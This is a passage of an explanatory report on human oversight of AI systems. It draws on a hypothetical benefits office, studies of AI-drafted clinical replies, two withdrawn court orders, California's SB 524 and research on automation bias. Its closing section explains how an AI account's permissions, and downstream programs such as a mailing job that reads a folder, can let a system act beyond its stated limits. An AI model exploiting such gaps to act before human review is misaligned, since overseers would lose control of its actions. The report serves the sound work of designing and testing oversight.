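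A targeted audit is a good way to help people whom the first check missed, but the office can't use it to estimate the overall miss rate, because it leaves out the claims that the system rates safest. Those claims may contain a whole type of error that was absent from the training examples. The office therefore also needs some random checks, and it should follow up complaints, successful appeals and later corrections among unflagged claims. These are its nearest equivalent to interval cancers, although a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, while a claimant underpaid by £10 a week may never find out.

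## Drafting: text that a person must adopt

After a caseworker settles a flagged claim, she has to write to the claimant, and the office may let its AI system draft the letter. The letter has no effect until she adopts it, so the safety of letting the system draft it depends on what she does before she signs.

### What adoption requires

A caseworker has properly adopted a drafted letter if she has read it, has checked its facts against the file and could have written something else. Her signature doesn't prove any of this. If the letter refuses a claim because of savings of £17,000 and she signs it without opening the bank statement, she has checked the wording but not the figure. If rewriting a letter would put her far behind her daily target, she couldn't realistically have written anything else.

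Checking a letter is also a different task from composing one. A caseworker composing a letter starts with the claimant's file and works out what matters, whereas one checking a draft starts with the text and looks up what it contains. She can confirm every sentence and still send a bad letter, because nothing in the text leads her to the facts it leaves out. Suppose the file includes a note that the claimant cares for a disabled child, which would entitle the claimant to more money. A caseworker who reads the file to write the letter will probably come across the note, but one who is checking five figures in a draft will look up only those figures.

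A draft narrows the caseworker's options in the same way. If it asks the claimant for a missing payslip, she will consider whether the request is clear and polite, but she is less likely to think of phoning the employer instead.

This limits how much time an office can safely save. Suppose a caseworker spends ten minutes on a letter, seven reading the file and three typing. A draft saves the three minutes of typing. If letters now take two minutes each, caseworkers have stopped reading most of the file, and part of what the office counts as an efficiency gain comes from skipped checks.

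### Doctors and planted errors

The best evidence on drafting comes from medicine. Many hospitals let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some now use AI to draft the replies.

In a 2025 simulation, researchers gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors that the doctors were supposed to notice and correct. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the erroneous drafts.

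Because the researchers planted the errors, they knew exactly which drafts were wrong, which a hospital seldom knows about its own messages. But this also means the result can't show how often real drafts are wrong. If 3% of real drafts contained a serious error (a rate made up for illustration) and doctors missed two thirds of them, 20 of every 1,000 messages would go out with a serious error. Doctors may also take less care in a simulation because no patient will read the reply, or more care because they know researchers will check it.

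Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to catch than wrong statements in a fluent reply because they often make a sentence look odd. A doctor may also remember what she and the patient said. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot.

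### What clinicians do with real drafts

Clinicians discard or rewrite a large share of drafts. In a New York health system, 75 staff used 19.4% of their AI-written drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Better prompts raised the share used from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had more text to look through.

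A Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases, but they kept more than a tenth of its text in fewer than half of those, or about a quarter of all messages.

One of the Dutch exchanges illustrates the difference between checking and composing. A patient who had had norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample. The draft said that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. The clinician agreed about the three weeks but saw that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation. They advised waiting four weeks and explained what might follow if the value was high. Someone who checked only the draft's statement about norovirus would have found no error.

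Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the largest field study, an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The AI's replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. Her doctor deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant.

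The doctor couldn't have found that question by checking the draft. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, a smaller analysis of drafts in primary care, also found that they often lacked suitable follow-up questions. The model in that study had access to patients' medications but not their appointment notes, so a doctor who relied on its drafts would have been using less of the record than was available.

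These studies mainly measure how much of the drafted text clinicians keep, not how many errors reach patients. The high rejection rate is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that clinicians don't sign everything, but a clinician who rejects four drafts out of five may still read the fifth too quickly.

The time savings are also uncertain. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study, said that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but that editing three quarters of a draft may take longer than writing the reply themselves. He guessed that a draft would help doctors substantially only if they had to edit less than 30% of it. The team has not yet measured how long editing takes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, found inconsistent time savings, even though many clinicians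 felt less burdened.

Better models will probably reduce the editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Replies from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit them less. The researchers didn't measure editing time or establish that the replies were safe. Better drafts also make it harder for a hospital to tell whether staff are checking them, because an unedited reply could mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it properly.

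### Two court orders that nobody had reviewed

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had used AI to prepare and that contained errors. In both cases, the draft had taken effect before anyone properly adopted it.

On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix. The opinion attributed to the defendants two quotations that didn't appear in the sources it cited. It also credited quotations to court decisions that didn't contain them, and reported that judges had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. The defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter to the judge.

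Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers prohibited this, but he had told staff so only verbally. Draft opinions normally went through several levels of review, including citation checks, but this early draft had not gone through them and "should have never been docketed" (entered in the court's official record).

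The other order came from Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi. On 20 July he temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error Ridden Rulings*. FedScoop reports that the errors in the two orders included misquotations and references to parties who weren't in the case. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that chambers had posted an early draft instead of the final version. He replaced the draft on 23 July.

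Neither judge explained who had posted the draft or whether he had read it himself. Their accounts suggest that review might have caught the errors, but that nothing stopped a document from reaching the docket without being reviewed. Neals's opinion stood for more than three weeks. The defendants' lawyers, who finally checked it, had a strong motive and were well placed to know what their clients had said, but few benefits claimants have that kind of help.

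Both judges then changed their procedures. Neals wrote down his ban on generative AI, strengthened his review policy and took unspecified action over the intern's conduct. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must attach printouts of all cited cases to the final draft. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) had issued interim guidance on 31 July, which recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases.

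Neals's written ban is still only a stated limit. It makes a breach easier to prove, but the intern could have broken it as easily as the verbal one. Wingate's printouts are a stronger control, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, and the next reader can see that a page is missing. Comparing a quotation with the printed page would also expose a misquoted judgment. But the printouts wouldn't have exposed the words falsely attributed to CorMedix's side, which needed checking against the company's own statements, so a source check has to cover every kind of source the draft uses.

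Neither judge described a change to the posting step. An account that can draft orders but not file them would address that gap, as long as only someone who had completed the review could file them.

The judges also removed the flawed orders from public view so that no one would cite them. The clerks' offices kept copies, and others survive as exhibits that parties filed in each case. Without the old version, an outsider couldn't see what had changed.

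### California's rule on police reports

California now requires police who use AI to draft a report to keep the AI's version. Some forces use software, such as Axon's Draft One, that writes reports from recordings. The governor signed the law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that this made California the first US state to require officers to disclose using AI to write reports. Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524* says the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies when AI drafts the narrative from body-worn or vehicle camera recordings or from an officer's dictation.

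A report covered by the law must name the AI program and prominently state that it was written "either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". The officer who prepared it must sign to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*. The signature can't show that the officer read the report or checked its facts.

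The police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report (PolicyRisk). The California Legislature defines a first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by AI". Liebert Cassidy Whitmore says the duty covers all drafts, but late amendments confined some of the bill's provisions to first drafts and official reports. An audit trail must identify the person who used AI to create the report and, according to the California Senate, any video or audio the report relied on.

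Suppose a signed report says a man reached for his waistband, but the footage shows only that he lowered one hand. Only the first draft can show whether the software or the officer introduced the error, because the signed report is the same either way. If the draft also says the man reached for his waistband, the software made the error and the officer adopted it. A defence lawyer can then ask the officer whether he remembers the movement or read about it. If the draft says the man lowered his hand, the officer changed it, and the lawyer can ask why.

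The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and its director, Kate Chatfield, argued that police narratives too often "become the default truth". An officer who writes a report from memory can also make mistakes, but one who has read the software's draft may find it hard to separate what he saw from what he read. The draft is the only record of what the software showed him.

Under SB 524, only the signed report counts as the officer's statement. This is fair to the officer, who didn't write the draft, and it makes him freer to correct it, because he isn't contradicting his own earlier statement. The law's weakness is that keeping a draft doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. If an officer signs 50 unedited reports a month, nobody will notice unless a supervisor or a lawyer compares the drafts with the signed reports. Keeping only the first draft also loses any versions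 between it and the signed report, such as a second draft that the officer generated because he disliked the first.

### Peer review without a score

Two scientific conferences have tested a different safeguard, in which AI comments on work but people still make the decision. In peer review, researchers usually comment on one another's papers and score them, and senior researchers use these comments and scores to decide which papers to accept.

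For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced them all in less than a day, for less than $1 per paper. The reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, and nobody had to adopt the AI's text as their own. They replaced no human reviewers, and every paper also had at least two human reviews in the first round.

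The researchers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to +2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues. In written comments, respondents most often criticised the AI for judging a paper's novelty and significance poorly. Whether a paper deserves acceptance depends heavily on both, which is a good reason to leave the score to people.

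Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. People may have kept control of the verdict, or the review may have influenced them without their noticing. Those who chose to answer may also not be typical. Even without a score, a long list of weaknesses can suggest rejection. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected acceptance.

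Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 flaws in published papers to test the system. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the underlying model. So an AI review that doesn't mention a flaw is only weak evidence that there isn't one, and a human reviewer still has to read the paper.

The 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also changed the order of work, by having people write their reviews before an AI system commented on them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive this feedback. The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper had already answered and unprofessional remarks. It didn't see the reviewers' scores. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see its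 comments, which the reviewer was free to ignore.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Some reviews selected for feedback got none, but even if none of those were updated, the share for all selected reviews would be 22%. The updated reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though Thakkar and colleagues had picked those cases from reviews that incorporated most of the feedback.

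The AI feedback improved the text of the reviews without clearly changing the verdicts. Average score changes didn't differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, which wasn't a statistically significant difference either. These results are good evidence for letting people write first, although feedback about clarity might not have changed many verdicts anyway.

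*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) warns that letting AI draft a whole review may inflate ratings. But neither conference tested the same AI comments with and without a score, so the trials can't show how much difference leaving out the score made.

### Controls on drafts in the benefits office

Keeping drafts is cheap, and the other checks depend on it. The benefits office would need to store the system's first version of each letter, the version the office sent and a record of which documents the system had used. It could then compare the two versions, but the amount of text changed wouldn't show how important the changes were. A caseworker who adds "I'm sorry for the delay" to every letter changes more text than one who corrects £29 to £92. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* similarly criticises studies for giving each medical note one overall similarity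 score, which doesn't show what the clinician changed. The office should instead compare the amounts, dates, reasons and outcomes in the two versions.

Even that comparison doesn't show whether the final letter is right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts state the wrong amount, and caseworkers change the amount in 60 letters. They may have corrected all 50 errors or introduced 60 new ones. To find out, someone has to check a random sample of letters against the claimants' files. A sample of 200 would include about ten of the wrong drafts. If seven of those ten went out uncorrected, the caseworkers would be doing about as badly as the doctors in the simulation. As with the checks on unflagged claims, the office would need several samples before it drew firm conclusions.

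An office could also require a source check to prevent the errors instead of counting them. The system could link each figure to its source document, which the caseworker would have to open before sending the letter. She might still open it without reading it. The check also covers only what is in the draft, so it would not lead her to the note about the disabled child. To catch omissions, she could read the file and write down the important facts before seeing the draft, much as the ICLR reviewers wrote first. This would take most of the time the draft was supposed to save. An office might reasonably require this extra step for letters that refuse or reduce an award, but not for letters that confirm an appointment.

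The office can also have the system fill in the claimant's details and the relevant rule but leave the conclusion blank, so that the caseworker has to enter the outcome and her reasons. If the software won't release a letter while those fields are empty, the limit is enforced, and she can't refuse a claim merely by failing to notice a sentence. A drop-down menu already set to "refuse" would defeat the purpose, as would a stock reason that she can paste into every letter.

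Leaving the conclusion blank is most useful when the system drafts the letter before anyone has decided the claim. If the caseworker has already recorded a decision, the blank only makes her retype it. The rest of the draft can also still suggest an outcome. If the letter lists three missed appointments but omits the hospital stay that explains them, most caseworkers will fill in the same conclusion.

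## Recommending: whether reviewers really decide

When the benefits office's system recommends £92 a week, the caseworker can approve the figure with one click. Her approval looks the same whether she worked out the award herself or never opened the file. Researchers have tested what reviewers do by giving professionals deliberately wrong advice and counting how many accept it.

### Two kinds of error

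Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the caseworker approves £92 although the payslips support £120. An error of omission is missing something because the system didn't flag it, such as an extra payment for a disabled child. She can avoid the first by questioning the figure on her screen, but a reminder to check that figure won't help with the second, because she has to look for something that nothing on the screen points to.

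Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained it by how people divide their attention. If a system is right 19 times in 20, a busy reviewer has good reason to turn her attention elsewhere, and she will then miss the one case it gets wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore warn that as a system becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can become more likely to get past reviewers.

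People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's good advice, which is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

That experiment and most of those below tested only errors of commission. This is a serious gap, because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI systems' medical advice were omissions.

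### Doctors shown wrong advice

In a well-known experiment from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports what happened when the suggestion was wrong:

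| Radiologists | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product. It's also unclear which way the high error rate affected the results. Radiologists who notice several bad suggestions may become suspicious and defer less than they would to a system that is seldom wrong.

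Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

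Newer trials use chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

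If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases, even though consulting ChatGPT was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of them did so. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from bad advice misleading physicians who would otherwise have been right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

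Some studies report much smaller effects, partly because they calculate the error rate over all assessments rather than only those where the AI was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting 29 wrong judgments and replacing 38 right ones with wrong ones. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. Experts couldn't make this error when the AI was right, so the chance that they accept wrong advice must be higher than 7%. Time pressure didn't change how often these errors occurred but seemed to make them larger.

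The choice of denominator matters even more in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted observations, and 12 of them met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong, which are the only ones where this harm was possible.

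### Recruiters, lenders and child-protection workers

In hiring, a biased system can influence people without making a mistake that any of them could catch. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Participants did this for several of 16 occupations, and made 1,526 selections in total. The candidates were about equally qualified, and their names and membership of student and community groups indicated their race.

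Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice was neutral. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. Under some conditions, the advice influenced even people who thought it was poor.

The candidates were equally good, so each recommendation was defensible on its own, and the bias appeared only across many selections. A careful reviewer who handles one case at a time can't see such a pattern. To find it, an employer has to count whom the system recommends and whom its staff choose.

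*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they repaid money, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well. The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to have no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. They told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

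Participants followed the two systems at the same low rate. Even when one applicant's overall grade was far higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. They overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and using it didn't reduce their bias about nationality. So a reviewer can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias or add her own. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

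Some officials do use advice well. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which child-protection workers received an algorithm's predictions while deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but didn't follow the predictions mechanically. The paper's simulations suggest that workers with the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone.

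*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an earlier study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that workers on a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was incorrect, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These workers probably did better than the résumé readers because they had information about the family besides the score. A reviewer who has only the information the system used has less reason to disagree with it.

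### Why a low override rate proves little

Institutions often judge human review by the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, but a low rate can result from either an accurate system or inattentive reviewers. Suppose two benefits offices each override 4% of recommendations. In the first, the system is wrong on four claims in every 100, and caseworkers correct all four. In the second, it is wrong on 20, and caseworkers correct four and approve the other 16.

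It can be hard to tell whether reviewers really decide. Spain's VioGén system assesses the risk of domestic violence, and according to the EDPS, an external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or they may have checked each case and usually agreed. We can't tell which from the percentage alone. Spain has since introduced a second version, VioGén 2.

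From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally change a person's category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, and that advisers had little training or guidance on when to make them. A low override rate would therefore not have shown that the categories were right, or even that advisers thought so.

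A high override rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes several studies in which people often overrode the system. In one, on sentencing, a defendant's race helped predict when the sentence departed from the algorithm's advice.

### Measuring influence

A better measure compares what reviewers do with the advice and without it:

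influence = agreement when reviewers see the advice − agreement when they don't

To measure this, the benefits office would have its system produce a recommendation for every claim but hide some at random from caseworkers. Caseworkers would decide those claims on their own, and the office would then check how often their decisions matched the hidden recommendations.

Suppose caseworkers' decisions match the system's recommendation on 96% of claims when they see it and 80% when they don't. The recommendation's influence is then 16 percentage points, and seeing it cuts disagreements by four fifths, from 20 claims in 100 to four. If their decisions had matched it 95% of the time without seeing it, the influence would have been only one point, but the override rate would still have been 4%.

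*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model of judges who see risk scores. In the model, a judge agrees with a recommendation at least as often as she responds to it, because she sometimes reaches the same conclusion independently. Someone trying to prove in court that a score determined outcomes would also learn more from how often recommendations influence judges than from how often judges override them.

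The office needs a fairly large test, because the 16-point difference has a margin of error of about four points with 400 claims in each group, but about 12 points with 50. The figure is also a net effect. If, of every 100 caseworkers, 18 switch to the recommended outcome because of the advice and two switch away from it, the influence is 16 per 100.

A trial can also change how much reviewers rely on the system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) considers what happens if people become more likely to agree with an algorithm each time they use it. A trial that hides the advice on some cases would then underestimate the advice's effect, because reviewers see less advice than in ordinary work and so rely on it less. The underestimate would grow as the trial gets longer. The office could instead randomly choose some caseworkers who always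 see recommendations and others who never do, but it would need many more caseworkers to get a reliable result.

### Planting wrong recommendations

Influence measures how much the advice changes outcomes, but not whether it improves them. If the system is right about the 16 claims on which caseworkers change their minds, the caseworkers are right to follow it. The office therefore also needs to measure the share of planted wrong recommendations that caseworkers catch.

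Airports use Threat Image Projection software, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this approach because people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails.

The benefits office could take recently closed claims whose correct outcome it knows, attach a wrong recommendation to each and put them in the ordinary queue. The claims are already settled, so a missed error harms nobody as long as the software keeps the new outcome from taking effect. The office should plant both kinds of error. One recommendation might use the wrong income, and another might be calculated correctly but leave out the disabled child.

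These four invented offices all have an override rate of 4%:

| Agreement with advice | Agreement without it | Influence | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95% | 1 point | 90% | The system is accurate and caseworkers check it |
| 96% | 95% | 1 point | 20% | Caseworkers make the same mistakes as the system |
| 96% | 80% | 16 points | 85% | Advice changes many outcomes, but caseworkers still check it |
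| 96% | 80% | 16 points | 20% | Caseworkers defer to the system |

The second office would look safe if it measured only the system's influence on its caseworkers. They don't defer to the system, but they might make the same errors without it, for example if they use the same outdated table of rents.

A caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error, so the office must also count how many correct recommendations she overturns. It can then use both figures in the earlier formula to calculate whether review reduces errors.

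Planted errors should be about as rare and as subtle as real ones. The trial in Pakistan put errors in half of one group's cases, which is practical for research but a much higher rate than in an ordinary queue. If the office plants errors in 2% of claims, it needs 2,000 claims to test caseworkers on 40 errors. If they catch 28 of the 40, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%. Obvious errors, such as an award of £9,200 a week, would make caseworkers look more careful than they are.

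An office that runs such tests has to be prepared for its reviewers to fail them. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it doesn't prevent harm or makes harm worse. This is close to Green's view that the institution should have to prove that its oversight works.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the system's, at least when the task isn't urgent. This should help, because a caseworker who has already calculated £120 is more likely to question a recommendation of £92.

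The evidence so far is disappointing, and deciding first clearly doesn't make reviewers immune to wrong advice. The pathology experts made their own estimates first and still spoiled more judgments than they corrected. The physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, yet about a third of those who had been right gave up their answer when the system was wrong. In the trial of 70 clinicians described earlier, accuracy was no better when the AI gave its opinion second than when it gave it first. These studies don't show that deciding first is useless, because only the last one compared the two orders, and it didn't focus on wrong advice.

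Deciding first does produce a useful record. If the caseworker enters £120, sees the recommendation and changes her figure to £92, the office can check the file to see whether she corrected an error or made one. But deciding first takes time, so an office might require it only for refusals and a random sample of other claims.

### Showing reasons or sources

Explanations can help reviewers check a system's reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm from systematically biased advice.

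Showing the model's full reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered alone, then after seeing the model's answer, and then after also seeing its reasoning. The reasoning didn't reduce the effect of biased answers, although the estimates are extremely imprecise.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' decisions depended heavily on whether the system's explanation looked convincing. Physicians rated whether the sources the system cited supported its answer. When their first answer was wrong and the system's was right, they adopted the system's answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% if they didn't. When their first answer was right and the system's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the system's answer, but in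 only eight of 23 if they thought one did.

Sources therefore helped physicians accept good advice, but were dangerous when they appeared to support a wrong answer. The researchers didn't randomly assign convincing sources, so the questions in those 23 cases may also have been harder. A source is still better than a bare assertion, because someone can open it and check.

Even an accurate explanation of an AI's recommendation may have little effect on whether reviewers follow it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could see on each screen how the AI graded every characteristic, including a double plus for being male. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one.

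Research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by the EDPS, suggests that explanations can reduce automation bias when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. Explanations probably help when they make the answer quicker to check, rather than only easier to believe.

### Showing confidence

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most encouraging trial of a remedy, a warning about particular cases. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious, deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. The ratings were averaged from three models from other companies or model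 families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The physicians received both parts of the warning together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they all get a benefits rule wrong in the same way, the light will be green, and the caseworker may check that claim less carefully than she would have without the light. An office that adopts this remedy should plant some errors under a green light.

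### Arguments on both sides, or no recommendation

Instead of recommending £92, the system could list the evidence for that award and the evidence for a higher one. This gives the caseworker something to weigh, and two opposing arguments are harder to accept without thinking. This remedy has less direct evidence behind it. The AI's summary of agreements and disagreements may have helped the 70 clinicians, but they also saw the AI's own assessment, so the effects of the two can't be separated in that trial.

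Listing both sides could also make decisions less accurate. If the evidence overwhelmingly supports £92, reading a persuasive case for £120 may lead the caseworker to reject the right answer. And if the system overlooked the disabled child, neither list will mention the child, so this remedy does little about errors of omission.

The office can prevent errors of commission by withholding the recommendation. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the advice corrects people and how often it misleads them. The dermatology physicians would have done worse without the advice, which corrected nearly five times as many answers as it spoiled. Without advice, the pathology experts would have been slightly better at judging which side of the threshold a sample fell on. In child protection, withholding the predictions might have led to more children being injured.

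An office can show caseworkers some of the system's conclusions and hide others. Suppose its caseworkers catch 80% of planted errors about income but only 10% of planted errors about who lives in a household. The office could keep showing the recommended income and hide any conclusion about the household until the caseworker has entered her own. Hiding it will make more of those awards wrong if the system is much better than she is at judging households, so the office should first compare her unaided accuracy with the system's.

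## Technical permissions that stop a system from acting

An office can limit what an AI system's account can do in other software, so that the system cannot act before a caseworker has reviewed its output. If the account can pay claims or send letters, the system may act on a wrong award before the caseworker can reject it.

### The enforcement test

A supervisor who checks the logs daily will discover a forbidden letter only after the system has sent it. Preventing the system from sending it requires credentials that permit only what the rule allows, and anything other software does with the system's output must also stay within the rule.

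A limit fails the test if the system's account can take the prohibited action, regardless of the system's past behaviour. For example, if a system is only allowed to draft letters but its account can send them, the limit fails even if the system has written 50,000 letters and sent none.

Offices can easily overlook what other programs do with a system's output. Suppose the system's account can't send anything but can save files to a folder, and a mailing program prints and posts whatever is in that folder each evening. The system can then send letters by saving them there. Similarly, a system that can fill in the award field on a claim can in effect make payments if the payment software pays whatever amount is entered there. To apply the test, the office needs a list of the account's permissions and a list of every program that reads what the account writes.

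### One letter-writing system, three set-ups

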